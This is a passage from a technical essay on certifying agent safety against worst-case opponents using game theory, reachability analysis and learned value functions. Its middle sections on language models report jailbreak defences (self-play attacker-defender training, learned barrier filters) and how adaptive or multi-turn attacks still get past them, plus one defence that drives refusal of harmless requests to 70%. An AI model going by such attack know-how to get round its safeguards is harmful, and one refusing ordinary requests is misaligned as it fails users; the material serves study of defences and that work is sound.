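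The replay argument still holds in these cases because, if the agent's policy is deterministic, replaying the opponent's recorded moves produces the same delayed or misleading observations. But the safe set from the previous section may be too large, because it was computed on the assumption that the agent knows the current state and the largest move the opponent can make. A workshop that sees its balance a week late has to keep enough money to cover whatever the seller could have charged since.

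### Who sees whose move in continuous time

When moves happen continuously there are no rounds, so "the opponent moves second" needs a definition. Bernhard explains that the obvious approach, in which both sides choose their actions from the current state, causes trouble. Good policies often jump from one action to another, and the equation of motion may then have no solution, or more than one.

The usual answer is to let the opponent choose a strategy $\gamma$, a rule that turns the agent's whole control signal $u$ into a disturbance signal $\gamma[u]$. The rule must be non-anticipative:

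$$\text{if } u(r)=\hat u(r) \text{ for almost all } r\le s, \text{ then } \gamma[u](r)=\gamma[\hat u](r) \text{ for almost all } r\le s.$$

As Bansal and colleagues put it, the opponent cannot respond differently to two control signals until the signals differ. It can use the agent's present action but not future ones. Without this condition, the model would be far too pessimistic. In the matching game where the opponent must pick first, an opponent that could look ahead would copy a bit the agent hasn't chosen yet, and the agent would lose a game it can always win.

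The game has its lower value when the opponent sees the agent's current action before choosing its own, and its upper value when the agent sees the opponent's action first. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, because seeing the other side's move can't hurt. If a round of the matching game is worth $-1$ to the agent for a match and $+1$ otherwise, the lower value is $-1$ and the upper value is $+1$.

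The two values agree under the Isaacs condition. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, state it for every time, state $x$ and vector $p$. Without the time variable it is

$$\max_u\min_d\; p\cdot f(x,u,d)=\min_d\max_u\; p\cdot f(x,u,d).$$

The vector $p$ stands for any gradient the value function might have. If the condition holds, neither side gains by seeing the other's action first, whatever the gradient is.

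It holds whenever the two sides' effects add up, so that $f(x,u,d)=f_0(x)+f_1(x,u)+f_2(x,d)$. The agent then maximises $p\cdot f_1$ and the opponent minimises $p\cdot f_2$, and neither choice depends on the other. The pendulum in the previous section has this form because the motor's push and the disturbance's push are separate terms. Ordinary pursuit games also have it, because each side steers only its own vehicle. When the effects don't separate, seeing the agent's current action gives the opponent a small advantage and makes the unsafe set slightly larger, according to an online guide by the CMU Intent Lab.

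The advantage of seeing the other side's action can be large. Suppose a margin $x$ changes at the rate $\dot x=-ud$, where the agent chooses $u$ and the opponent chooses $d$, each either $-1$ or $1$. The margin falls while the two match and rises while they differ. If it starts at 1 and the game lasts one unit of time, it ends at 0 if the opponent sees the agent's action and at 2 if the agent sees the opponent's.

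Buckdahn and colleagues show that random choices can close such a gap between the lower and upper values. They divide time into short intervals, and in each interval the two sides randomise independently, using only what happened before it began. As the intervals get shorter, the two values approach the same number. In the example, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin for each of 10,000 intervals. Whatever the opponent does, each interval raises or lowers the margin by 0.0001 with equal probability, so the final margin averages 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The coin did badly in the original matching game because a single match was fatal, whereas here each match lowers the margin only slightly and the gains nearly cancel the losses.

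Programs usually exchange messages one at a time, and then adding the two sides' effects is no longer enough. Suppose the next state is $x+u+d$, with $x=0$ and $u$ and $d$ each $-1$ or $1$, and the agent fails if it lands on 0. The opponent wins by picking $d=-u$ if it sees $u$, and the agent wins by picking $u=d$ if it sees $d$. In discrete time the designer has to compare the two orders using the value of the next state itself:

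$$\max_u\min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\min_d\max_u V\big(f(x,u,d)\big).$$

The order of moves doesn't change which states are safe if one of the opponent's moves is the worst for the agent whatever the agent does. In the shop game, a fee of 2 is always the worst if the agent stays and makes no difference if it leaves, so seeing the fee first would not give the agent any more safe states. The order matters when the opponent's best move depends on the agent's, as it does in guessing, blocking and timing.

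The opponent's head start also helps to settle what a value of exactly zero means in continuous time. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) proves that the opponent wins at zero if the failure set includes its boundary and the opponent can mix its moves smoothly. The 2005 theorem by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin omitted the second condition. In the counterexample, a point drifts towards a small obstacle straight ahead. The agent can push it sideways at any speed up to 1, but the opponent can push only at full speed, left or right.

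The agent waits until the opponent's pushes have moved the point slightly to one side, then pushes that way at full speed. The opponent can cancel this push but can't bring the point back, so the point misses the obstacle even though the value is zero. If the opponent could also push at intermediate speeds, it could cancel every push exactly and keep the point on course. The paper adds that these details shouldn't worry practitioners, and a designer can avoid the issue by certifying only states with a positive value.

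### Success that is nearly certain

When the agent also has a goal to reach, randomising can bring its chance of success as close to certainty as one likes without reaching it. De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate this with a game called hide-or-run. A player hiding behind a small hill wants to get home dry, and an opponent has a single snowball. In each round, the player hides or runs and the opponent simultaneously waits or throws. The player gets wet only if they run in the same round that the opponent throws. Once the opponent has thrown and missed, the player can run home safely.

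If the player runs with probability $p$ in each round, the chance of getting home is at least $1-p$, because the opponent would have to throw in the same round that the player runs. With $p=1\%$ the chance is at least 99%, and with $p=0.1\%$ at least 99.9%. It never reaches 100%, since a player who always hides may never get home, and one who runs may be hit. De Alfaro and colleagues call a state limit-sure if the player can bring the chance of success as close to 100% as desired. In an almost-sure state, a single policy succeeds with probability one, and in a sure state every possible run of the game succeeds.

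A player who wants to be nearly certain of winning may have to wait a long time. If the player runs with probability $p=0.1\%$ in each round and the opponent keeps waiting, the player hides for about a thousand rounds on average. With a deadline of $N$ rounds, the player's best strategy is to choose the round for running uniformly at random, and to run earlier if the opponent has already thrown the snowball. This succeeds with probability $1-1/N$, so a purchasing agent that has ten chances to get one payment past an attacker who can attack only once can't guarantee more than a 90% chance of success.

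*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) notes that in pure safety games with finitely many states and moves, the player who wants to stay inside a set always has an optimal policy, while the player who wants to reach a set may only have policies that come arbitrarily close to optimal. So if an agent trying to stay inside a safe set can push its risk of failure as near to zero as it likes, it can also make the risk exactly zero.

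Where some risk remains, the standard method for computing it starts from an estimate that is too low and improves it step by step until two successive estimates nearly agree. Grobelna and colleagues point out that the result can still be arbitrarily far from the true value, so a certificate could understate the risk from an opponent trying to reach the failure set. Their method also computes an estimate that is too high and stops only when the high and low estimates are close. Earlier published attempts at such a stopping rule contained errors.

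### Programs that read the request first

Many programs that an agent deals with read its message before they answer. A shop's server receives an order and then returns a price, and a payment service reads a transfer and may then add a fee. In the matching game, this is the first row of the table, where the opponent sees the agent's bit. An agent built on a language model often picks its words partly at random, but the randomness doesn't protect it here because the server receives the finished order before answering.

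A designer can sometimes change the order of moves. If the seller must commit to a price before the agent decides whether to buy, the agent moves second on that decision. Sealed bids make the moves simultaneous. De Alfaro and colleagues recommend their games for such cases, where the moves in a distributed system stay hidden until their combined effect appears. But the agent's request for a price is also a move that the seller can read, so the model has to treat each message as a separate turn. A binding price would not add any safe balances for the workshop, because the workshop must buy even at the worst price.

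Getting the order of moves wrong can make a certificate invalid. For example, a designer might assume that the agent sees the final price before it pays, when the server can still change the price after the order arrives. In the matching game, a designer who made the same mistake would certify every state as safe, even though the agent loses from all of them. Overestimating what the opponent sees is a safer mistake because, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes, a safety guarantee that holds against the better-informed opponent also holds against any less informed one.

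## Solving large games with trained opponents

When a game has too many states for a grid, designers can train a neural network to estimate the value function from simulated play. Training adjusts the network until its estimates roughly satisfy the Isaacs equation in the states the simulation visits. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) reports earlier uses of this approach on systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times as many as a grid can handle.

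### Learning the value function

The plain Isaacs equation is a poor training target because it has false solutions. If $V$ equals a constant $c$ lower than the smallest margin, both sides of the equation equal $c$ in every state, although $V$ carries no information about safety. The grid method avoids such solutions by starting from $V_0=g$, but a network starts from arbitrary values.

In 2019, Fisac and colleagues removed the false solutions by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For an agent without an opponent, their discounted safety Bellman equation is

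$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

If two guesses at $V$ differ by at most $e$, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma e$. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting guess.

Discounting also gives distant failures less weight, which can make an unsafe state look safe. In the shop game without its exit, suppose the platform always charges 2. A shop with a balance of 5 then loses 1 a week and fails in the fifth week, so the true value is −1. With $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted value is $+0.31$, and the state looks safe. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is $-0.85$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the equation approaches the undiscounted one.

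### Training the opponent too

ISAACS extends this method to two players. It trains a policy for the agent, a policy for the opponent, and a critic that estimates the value.

Each game starts from a randomly drawn state. The opponent is drawn from a leaderboard of past versions, with higher win rates making a version more likely to be chosen. Playing many past opponents keeps the agent from specialising against one. After some play, the algorithm fits the critic to a two-player version of the discounted equation, and adjusts the opponent to lower the critic's estimate and the agent to raise it. It updates the agent less often than the opponent, which gives the opponent time to adapt to the current agent and roughly reproduces the advantage of moving second. Occasionally, the newest versions play all those on the leaderboard, and the algorithm removes the weakest.

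Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true answer on a grid. The grid held about 91 million values, over a thousand times the number of parameters in the critic. Agents trained against random disturbances quickly became unsafe as the allowed disturbance grew. The agent trained against the strongest opponent came close to the grid's optimal policy.

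### What a weak opponent hides

Let $J(\pi,\sigma)$ be the lowest margin along the way when the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the opponent follows $\sigma$. For any particular opponent $\hat\sigma$ that the model allows,

$$J(\pi,\hat\sigma)\;\ge\;\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\sigma).$$

The agent does at least as well against the trained opponent $\hat\sigma$ as against the worst opponent. So if $\hat\sigma$ makes the agent fail, the failure is real, but if it doesn't, a stronger opponent still might.

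Suppose the shop agent always stays, and training has produced a platform that charges 1 a week. The balance starts at 5 and never changes, so the agent appears to have a margin of 4 forever. But a platform that charges 2 a week, which is permitted, ruins the same agent in five weeks, so a certificate based on the trained platform would be unsound.

A badly trained agent is a much smaller problem than a badly trained opponent. It avoids failure from fewer states, which only makes the certified set smaller, provided the check covers every opponent.

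A simulated game against a trained opponent can wrongly predict that an agent will stay safe. In Hsu and colleagues' race car experiment, this happened in 12% of the states from which the trained agent fails against the true worst case.

One remedy is to keep the trained agent but replace the trained opponent with a check against every allowed disturbance. Before accepting a proposed action, a safety filter simulates the agent's fallback policy for a fixed number of steps. At each step, it computes a set containing every state the system could reach under any allowed disturbance. It accepts the action only if none of these sets overlaps the failure set. If the check passes with a lookahead of $H$ steps, the filter keeps the system safe for at least $H+1$ steps. The guarantee becomes permanent if the lookahead always ends in a set where a known policy can keep the system indefinitely.

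The researchers ran three filters from 395 starting states against the grid's worst-case opponent. A filter that relied on the sign of the critic kept the car safe in 94% of runs, and one that simulated the trained opponent did so in 99%. The filter that enclosed all disturbances reached 100% with a lookahead of 50 steps, but it intervened more often. It works because a disturbance can shift the car only slightly in each step, so the enclosure stays small. A user's next sentence or a seller's next offer can change the situation much more.

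Later work has improved the training, but the inequality still applies. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its version of the training converges locally to an equilibrium of the game, but an opponent that plays in a completely different way might still win. Likewise, the perfect record of the four-legged robot that Oh and colleagues tested holds only against their trained opponent.

### The defeat of superhuman Go programs

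Go is a good test of how far a trained opponent can fall short of the worst-case one. The rules fix every legal move and a computer can simulate the game exactly, so if a strong program loses, the cause can't be a faulty model of the environment.

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned from millions of games against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an opponent only to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by steering KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, though it didn't play Go well in general. Human experts then learned the method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Self-play hadn't exposed the weakness because a copy of KataGo misjudges the same positions and so has little chance of exploiting them.

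A year later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three repairs in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They trained the program on hand-built examples of the troublesome positions, trained it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and changed the network's architecture. Some of the repaired programs stopped the known attackers, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same idea. Training an agent until one opponent stops winning therefore gives a designer little evidence of how the agent will do against the next.

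### Self-play for language models

Researchers now use similar games to train language models to refuse harmful requests. The opponent is an attacker that writes prompts, and the agent is a defender that answers them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues have one model play both roles while a separate model judges the answers. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own policy, the defender answers every prompt safely.

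At equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe answer. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe answer, and 0 for a refusal. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1, so the equilibrium score must already be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

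Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. "Safe" also means rated safe by the judging model. Actual training penalises the defender for refusing harmless requests, which the paper treats as a constraint on which defenders are allowed. The paper says the theorem carries over unchanged, but the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, and the constraint rules that defender out. The proof then needs another allowed defender that is safe against every prompt, and a certificate would have to establish that one exists.

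In training, the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100%. Attackers from outside the training did much better than the trained opponent. An automated attacker that plans over several turns succeeded against 88% of targets on a 7-billion-parameter model before the training and 80% after it. The training game lasts only one exchange, so this attacker could make moves that the trained opponent could not. Another attacker, which repeatedly refines a single message, is closer to the training game, and its success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. The training helped, but the trained opponent was still far from the worst case, since even this second attacker succeeded 18.5% of the time.

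Training both sides together produces a more varied opponent. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender adapted too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that an attacker whose score is the negative of the defender's has too easy a task, because it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Training then misses the equilibrium, and the defender ends up fragile. They use separate models for the attacker and defender, and reward the attacker for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused. This gives the attacker a more useful objective, but an equilibrium of the new game covers only attackers with those aims, so it excludes a third party that is content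 with gibberish.

### Learned barriers for conversations

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and trains a barrier function to watch it. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, summarise a conversation as a list of numbers $x$, which serves as the state. A network $h(x,u)$ predicts whether a new user message $u$ would lead to an unsafe answer, with negative numbers meaning safe. The barrier takes the worst case over all reasonable next messages:

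$$\phi(x)=\max_{u}h(x,u)+\eta,$$

where $\eta\ge 0$ is a safety margin. If $\phi$ is negative now and stays negative after every reasonable next message, throughout the conversation, then the model never gives an unsafe answer, assuming that the learned networks are accurate.

Nobody can list every reasonable message, so the training uses messages from known attack methods and assumes that each was the worst available at that point. The trained-opponent inequality applies again because a recorded message can score no higher than the maximum over all messages. The barrier's estimated value can therefore be negative when its true value is positive.

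The filter worked well against the attack methods used in training. For GPT-4o, success rates fell from 60% to 3.5% for one method, from 56.5% to 26% for another and from 72.5% to 32.5% for a third. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of the filter without two of the methods. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it still cut the success rates of those two methods from above 40% to 17.5% and 15%.

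An outside test found less consistent results. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran the published filter against seven attack methods. Two succeeded only 7.5% of the time, but two others succeeded 85.8% and 87.4% of the time. The average success rate was 50.6%, compared with 74.9% without a defence. The test used $\eta=0$, whereas the main results of Hu and colleagues use a slightly larger margin, so the filter might have done better at that stricter setting. However, on the 8-billion-parameter model, the stricter setting lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 66% to under 47%.

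In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) place the barrier inside the language model. They train networks to separate the model's internal states during safe answers from those during unsafe ones. If the state crosses the learned boundary while the model writes, the method pushes it back with a small correction. The theorem behind the method covers one step at a time and holds only if the learned boundary matches what people mean by safe. Tran, Verma and colleagues state that the method offers no strict worst-case guarantee for the text itself.

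Its experiments on four models compare nine fixed attack methods, all represented in the training data, with an adaptive attack that optimises against the defended model.

| Model | Fixed attacks, with barrier | Adaptive attack, with barrier | Adaptive attack, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.8% | 19.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.7% | 24.8% | 62.0% |
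| Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 1.6% | 72.0% |

The adaptive attack gets past the defence on Gemma more than half the time, even though the defence looks perfect against the fixed attacks. The low figure for Llama2 is encouraging, but it too comes from testing against one attacker. With stronger corrections, Tran and colleagues cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen2 to about 1%, but the model then refused 70% of the harmless requests in a test of over-caution, up from 28% without the defence.

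### Checking a learned value function by sampling

A designer can measure a network's errors without knowing how it was trained. The simplest method is to draw $N$ states at random from those the network classifies as safe and simulate the agent from each one. If a fraction $p$ of these states led to failure, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^N$. With 6,905 draws and $p=0.1\%$, that chance is about one in a thousand. If every run succeeds, the designer can say with 99.9% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the states are wrongly certified.

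If some runs fail, the designer can raise the threshold from $V\ge 0$ to a level above every failure and check the smaller set with new samples. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) similarly uses sampling to bound the error of a neural value function and shrinks the certified set to match. This gives the designer a probabilistic guarantee, which training alone can't provide.

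A failure rate estimated from test runs applies only to the distribution of states and the opponent used in the test. If the race car's 395 runs were independent, the absence of failures implies with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.8%. This is strong evidence because the opponent came from the grid solution. The same result against a trained opponent would bound only how often that particular opponent wins.

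Third parties also don't pick situations at random. If 0.1% of the certified states are wrongly certified, a seller who finds one can try to steer every purchase towards it. A last-moment safety filter makes this easier, because small errors in the value matter most at the edge of the certified set.

Sampling the opponent's moves has the same limit. Suppose a payment service has two possible responses at each of 30 steps, and only one of the roughly one billion sequences makes a fixed agent fail. A tester who tries 6,905 random sequences has about a six-in-a-million chance of finding it. The tester can correctly report that the agent fails on fewer than 0.1% of random sequences, but a payment service that follows the failing sequence can still make the agent fail every time.

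## How the safe set shrinks and disappears

Even an exactly computed safe set may be empty, or may contain only states from which the agent must stop at once. We call either result a collapse. A slightly stronger opponent can cause one, and in simple games we can calculate exactly how strong the opponent has to be.

### When the opponent pushes harder than the agent

Suppose an agent manages a warehouse's stock of one product, which must stay within $L$ units of a target. Let $x$ be the difference between the stock and the target. The agent can order or send back up to $U$ units a day, and customers can buy or return up to $D$ units a day:

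$$\dot x=u+d,\qquad |u|\le U,\quad |d|\le D.$$

If $D\le U$, every state in the band is safe forever. When the stock reaches the edge, the agent pushes it inward at the full rate $U$, and the customers can't push outward any faster. If $D>U$, the customers can move the stock away from the target by at least $D-U$ units a day, whatever the agent does. To last $T$ days, the agent has to start at least $(D-U)T$ units from the edge, so the safe states are those within a distance of

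$$L-(D-U)T$$

from the target.

Let $L=100$ and $U=10$. If $D=8$, the whole band is safe. If $D=12$, the agent loses 2 units a day, so it can be sure of lasting 20 days only if it starts within 60 units of the target. To be sure of lasting 50 days, it must start exactly on target, and no state is safe for longer than that.

When $D=10$, the two sides are tied, and the agent is still safe because it can match every sale with an order. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) describes a similar tie between two identical cars. If they start out parallel, the car trying to escape can keep its distance forever by copying the pursuer.

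For a certificate with no end date, the safe set shrinks from the whole band to nothing once $D$ passes 10. With $D=10.01$, an agent that starts on target can stay in the band for 10,000 days, or about 27 years, while with $D=100$ it can stay for about one day. The permanent safe set is empty in both cases, so a designer who asks only about permanent safety can't tell the two warehouses apart. A one-year certificate would cover most of the band in the first warehouse and none of it in the second.

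When the two sides control acceleration instead of speed, the requirement grows more gradually. Suppose an automated car is catching up with the car ahead at $v$ metres per second. The automated car can brake at up to $U$ and the car ahead at up to $D$, both in metres per second squared. In the worst case the closing speed falls at the rate $U-D$, so it takes $v/(U-D)$ seconds to reach zero. The average closing speed over that time is $v/2$, and the gap must therefore be more than

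$$\frac{v^2}{2(U-D)}.$$

With $v=10$ and $U=6$, this gives:

| Hardest braking by the car ahead, $D$ | Gap needed | Time until the gap stops closing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 m | 2.5 s |
| 5 | 50 m | 10 s |
| 5.9 | 500 m | 100 s |
| 6 | No gap is enough | Never |

Raising $D$ from 2 to 3 as a precaution adds about 4 metres to the gap, but raising it from 5 to 5.9 adds 450 metres. Near the threshold, a small error in either car's braking limit can therefore determine whether the certificate covers any realistic traffic.

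But the 500 metres come from a flaw in the model, which lets the car ahead brake to a halt and then accelerate backwards. Braking at 5.9 metres per second squared for 100 seconds changes its velocity by 590 metres per second. If neither car can reverse, and the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other at 20, the car ahead stops within 34 metres and the automated car within 75, so a gap of just over 41 metres is enough. If the car ahead can brake harder, with $D=8$, a little over 50 metres is enough, although the original model has no safe states at all for that value.

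### The homicidal chauffeur

An agent can also avoid failure by being more agile than its opponent. In Isaacs's homicidal chauffeur problem, the agent is a pedestrian who can change direction instantly, and the opponent is a driver whose car is faster but can't turn tightly.

Let $c$ be the distance at which the car hits the pedestrian, $R$ the car's smallest turning radius, and $\gamma$ the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, which is less than 1. Hobertson, in *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games*, gives an elementary derivation of the condition under which the car can always win:

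$$\frac{c}{R}>\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}+\gamma\arcsin\gamma-1.$$

In *A cooperative Homicidal Chauffeur game*, Bopardikar, Bullo and Hespanha use the same threshold, which they state for cars whose turning radius is at least 2.5 times $c$.

Hobertson describes the chase from the driver's point of view. The centres of the car's two tightest turning circles, one on each side, are safe spots because the car can't turn sharply enough to reach them. The pedestrian tries to move sideways towards one of them. Below the threshold, the pedestrian can do this from anywhere that isn't too close to the car. Above it, a pedestrian far ahead can't get out of the way in time. A pedestrian who starts close to the car but out of its reach can't escape either, because the driver can drive away and come back from a distance.

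For a turning radius of 10 metres, the thresholds are:

| Pedestrian's speed as a share of the car's | The car can always win if $c$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.31 m |
| 50% | 1.28 m |
| 80% | 3.42 m |

For a pedestrian who moves at half the car's speed, widening the car enough to raise $c$ from 1.2 to 1.3 metres therefore shrinks the safe set from nearly the whole car park to nothing.

An agent has no safe states if its opponent is both faster and more agile. Exarchos and Tsiotras, in *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game*, study a pursuer that can turn instantly and an evader that can't. A faster pursuer wins from every starting position. If the pursuer is no faster, the evader has safe states, including every state in which it is not moving towards the pursuer, because it can escape by driving straight.

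The safe set can be empty even if the driver doesn't play perfectly. *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies* (Patra, Jha and Hota, 2026) gives a steering rule that uses only the distance to the evader and the angle between the car's heading and the line to the evader. The paper proves that the car catches any slower evader in finite time if it can turn tightly enough. For a pedestrian at half the car's speed, the condition is $c/R>1+\pi/2$, or about 2.6. This is twenty times Isaacs's threshold, but a driver who meets it can catch the pedestrian without knowing which way the pedestrian is running.

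Simple strategies seem to need a large advantage in other versions of the game too. In *Multiplayer Homicidal Chauffeur Reach-Avoid Games via Guaranteed Winning Strategies*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021) study a car that guards a region the pedestrian wants to enter. Their strategy keeps the car pointed at where it could intercept the pedestrian. From suitable starting positions, it works exactly when $c$ is at least $R$ times a number that depends only on the speed ratio, which is about 1.4 for a car twice as fast as the pedestrian.

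### A car between two others

An agent that is safe against either of two opponents alone may not be safe against both together, as with the platform and the payment service earlier. If two warehouse customers could each buy or return 6 units a day, their combined 12 units would exceed the agent's 10, and no state would be permanently safe.

In the warehouse, a larger daily order limit would solve the problem. But more control authority makes no difference in an example that Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) give in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, a short paper they describe as work in progress. An automated car drives in a single lane between two cars with human drivers, and it fails if either gap closes. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2, and the others at up to 1.5. When the only other car is the one in front, the safe set is non-empty. When the car behind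 is added as a second opponent, the safe set is empty.

To see why, let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be the accelerations of the front, middle and rear cars. The front gap $g_1$ and the rear gap $g_2$ satisfy

$$\ddot g_1=a_1-a_2,\qquad \ddot g_2=a_2-a_3,\qquad \ddot g_1+\ddot g_2=a_1-a_3.$$

The middle car's acceleration cancels out of the sum. If the front car brakes at 1.5 m/s² while the rear car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the total space shrinks with an acceleration of 3 m/s². Suppose all three cars start at the same speed with 100 metres of space in total. At least one gap must close within $\sqrt{200/3}$ seconds, or about 8.2, because no space is left by then. A longer starting distance only delays the collision, and a more powerful engine in the middle car can only change which car it hits.

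The space runs out even if only one of the two drivers is hostile. If the front car holds its speed, the total space still shrinks with an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², and 100 metres last about 11.5 seconds.

Bahati and colleagues get a non-empty safe set back by changing only the rear driver. They assume that this driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula from traffic research, which sets the acceleration to

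$$a\left(1-\left(\frac{v_3}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{g_2}\right)^2\right).$$

Here $a$ is the driver's maximum acceleration, $v_3$ the current speed, $v_0$ the desired speed, and $s^*$ the desired gap, which grows with the driver's speed, reaction time and closing speed. The opponent now chooses only the reaction time, within limits, while the front driver can still do anything.

The rear driver still brakes even under the worst choice. Suppose the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking rate are both 1.5 metres per second squared, the preferred speed is 30 metres per second and the current speed is 20. With a reaction time of zero and a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the driver wants a gap of 20 metres. If the actual gap is 10 metres, the last term in the formula is 4 and the driver brakes as hard as the limits allow.

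The new certificate doesn't cover a driver who accelerates on purpose or has fallen asleep. Bahati and colleagues warn that a specific driver model may sometimes fail to capture human behaviour, and that its accuracy depends on the driver and the situation.

The middle car is in trouble partly because it can't leave the lane, so it is always between its pursuers, one in front and one behind. According to *Escaping a Polygon* (2020), an evader on an open plane can escape any number of equally fast pursuers exactly when it starts outside their convex hull, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. An evader that is even slightly faster can escape any number of pursuers from any starting position.

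Pursuers who must turn gradually can also work together to trap an evader whom none of them could be sure of catching alone. Bopardikar and colleagues design a formation, modelled partly on dolphins herding fish, in which the pursuers follow one another in a chain and then close it into a ring that the evader can't cross without being caught. The number of pursuers needed to guarantee capture this way grows without limit as the evader's speed approaches theirs.

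### No way out

The shop game from earlier had three safe balances, 3, 4 and 5, only because the agent could pay 2 and leave the platform. If the agent can't leave, it still earns 1 a week and the platform can still take up to 2, so in the worst case the balance falls by 1 each week.

| Round | Balance deleted | Worst balance next week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, which is failure |
| 2 | 2 | 1, deleted in round 1 |
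| 3 | 3 | 2, deleted in round 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3, deleted in round 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4, deleted in round 4 |

No safe state is left. Raising the cap on the balance from 5 to 1,000 would add 995 rounds, and the safe set would still end up empty. A deadline would help, since an agent that has to survive only three weeks is safe with a balance of 4 or 5.

An exit helps only if the agent can afford it. If leaving costs 4, an agent with a balance of 5 can leave and have 1 left, but an agent with 4 would have nothing left. A balance of 5 is then the only safe state, and the agent has to leave immediately because a week on the platform could reduce its balance to 4. The safe set still contains that one state, but the certificate covers an agent that never does any business.

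In the pursuit game studied in *Capture Pursuit Games on Unbounded Domains*, the evader is always captured if the arena is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edge.

Whether any state is safe can depend on what counts as capture. Hobertson describes a gladiator and a hungry lion in a circular arena who can run at the same speed. The gladiator runs in a series of straight steps, each at right angles to the line from the centre of the arena to him and away from the lion's half. The steps get shorter, so he never reaches the wall, but their total length is infinite and the lion never touches him. *Escaping a Polygon* notes that the lion can still get as close as it likes. Every state with some distance between them is therefore safe if failure means exact contact, but no state is safe if failure means coming within a millimetre. A designer who adds a small safety margin to the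 failure set can thus empty the safe set.

### Finding or artefact

An empty safe set proves that in the model, whatever the starting state and the agent's policy, some allowed course of events ends in failure. Neither better training nor a better safety filter can change this, so the designer knows to change the system instead of looking for a policy. The calculation also shows how large the change must be. For example, a warehouse with $D=12$ needs permission to order or return 2 more units a day, or else a certificate that expires within 50 days.

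The opponent can often win these games without a clever strategy. Customers who buy 12 units a day for more than 100 days will push the stock below its lower limit in any warehouse like this one, even if it starts at the upper limit, and whether or not they know that an agent runs it. Dangerous driving, too, can come from carelessness or malice. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, tested a full-size automated car that had to swap lanes with another car beside it. Their controller always kept an escape manoeuvre available, whatever the other car did next, and avoided collisions even when that car behaved dangerously. Worst-case analysis left enough safe states for close driving in that test, which gives designers some reason to take an empty safe set seriously.

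One argument for treating the collapse of the safe set as an artefact is that real drivers rarely behave like the worst-case opponent. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, object that a two-sided game puts all the other drivers on one team and makes the automated car extremely cautious about behaviour that is unlikely to occur. A driver who rams the car ahead risks injury, and most drivers brake. People drive safely in a single lane between other cars every day, although the three-car model has no safe state for a car in that position.

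An empty safe set is also little use to an agent that is already running, because a safety filter would have to reject every action, including those of its fallback policy. The set also doesn't distinguish between states outside it, which can differ greatly in how long they can stay safe. With $D=12$, a warehouse that starts on target can last 50 days against the worst customers, and one that starts 90 units away can last only 5, but both are outside the permanent safe set. A designer can tell them apart by computing how long each state can stay safe. In the shop game without an exit, this time is the round in which the algorithm deletes the state.

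Some collapses come from the method of analysis and would disappear with a better one. Leung and colleagues describe planners that compute everywhere another car could be at each future moment, then search for a route that avoids all those places. As the planning horizon lengthens, the region to avoid grows until there may be no route left. This method does not account for the automated car's ability to respond, since it will detect what the other driver does.

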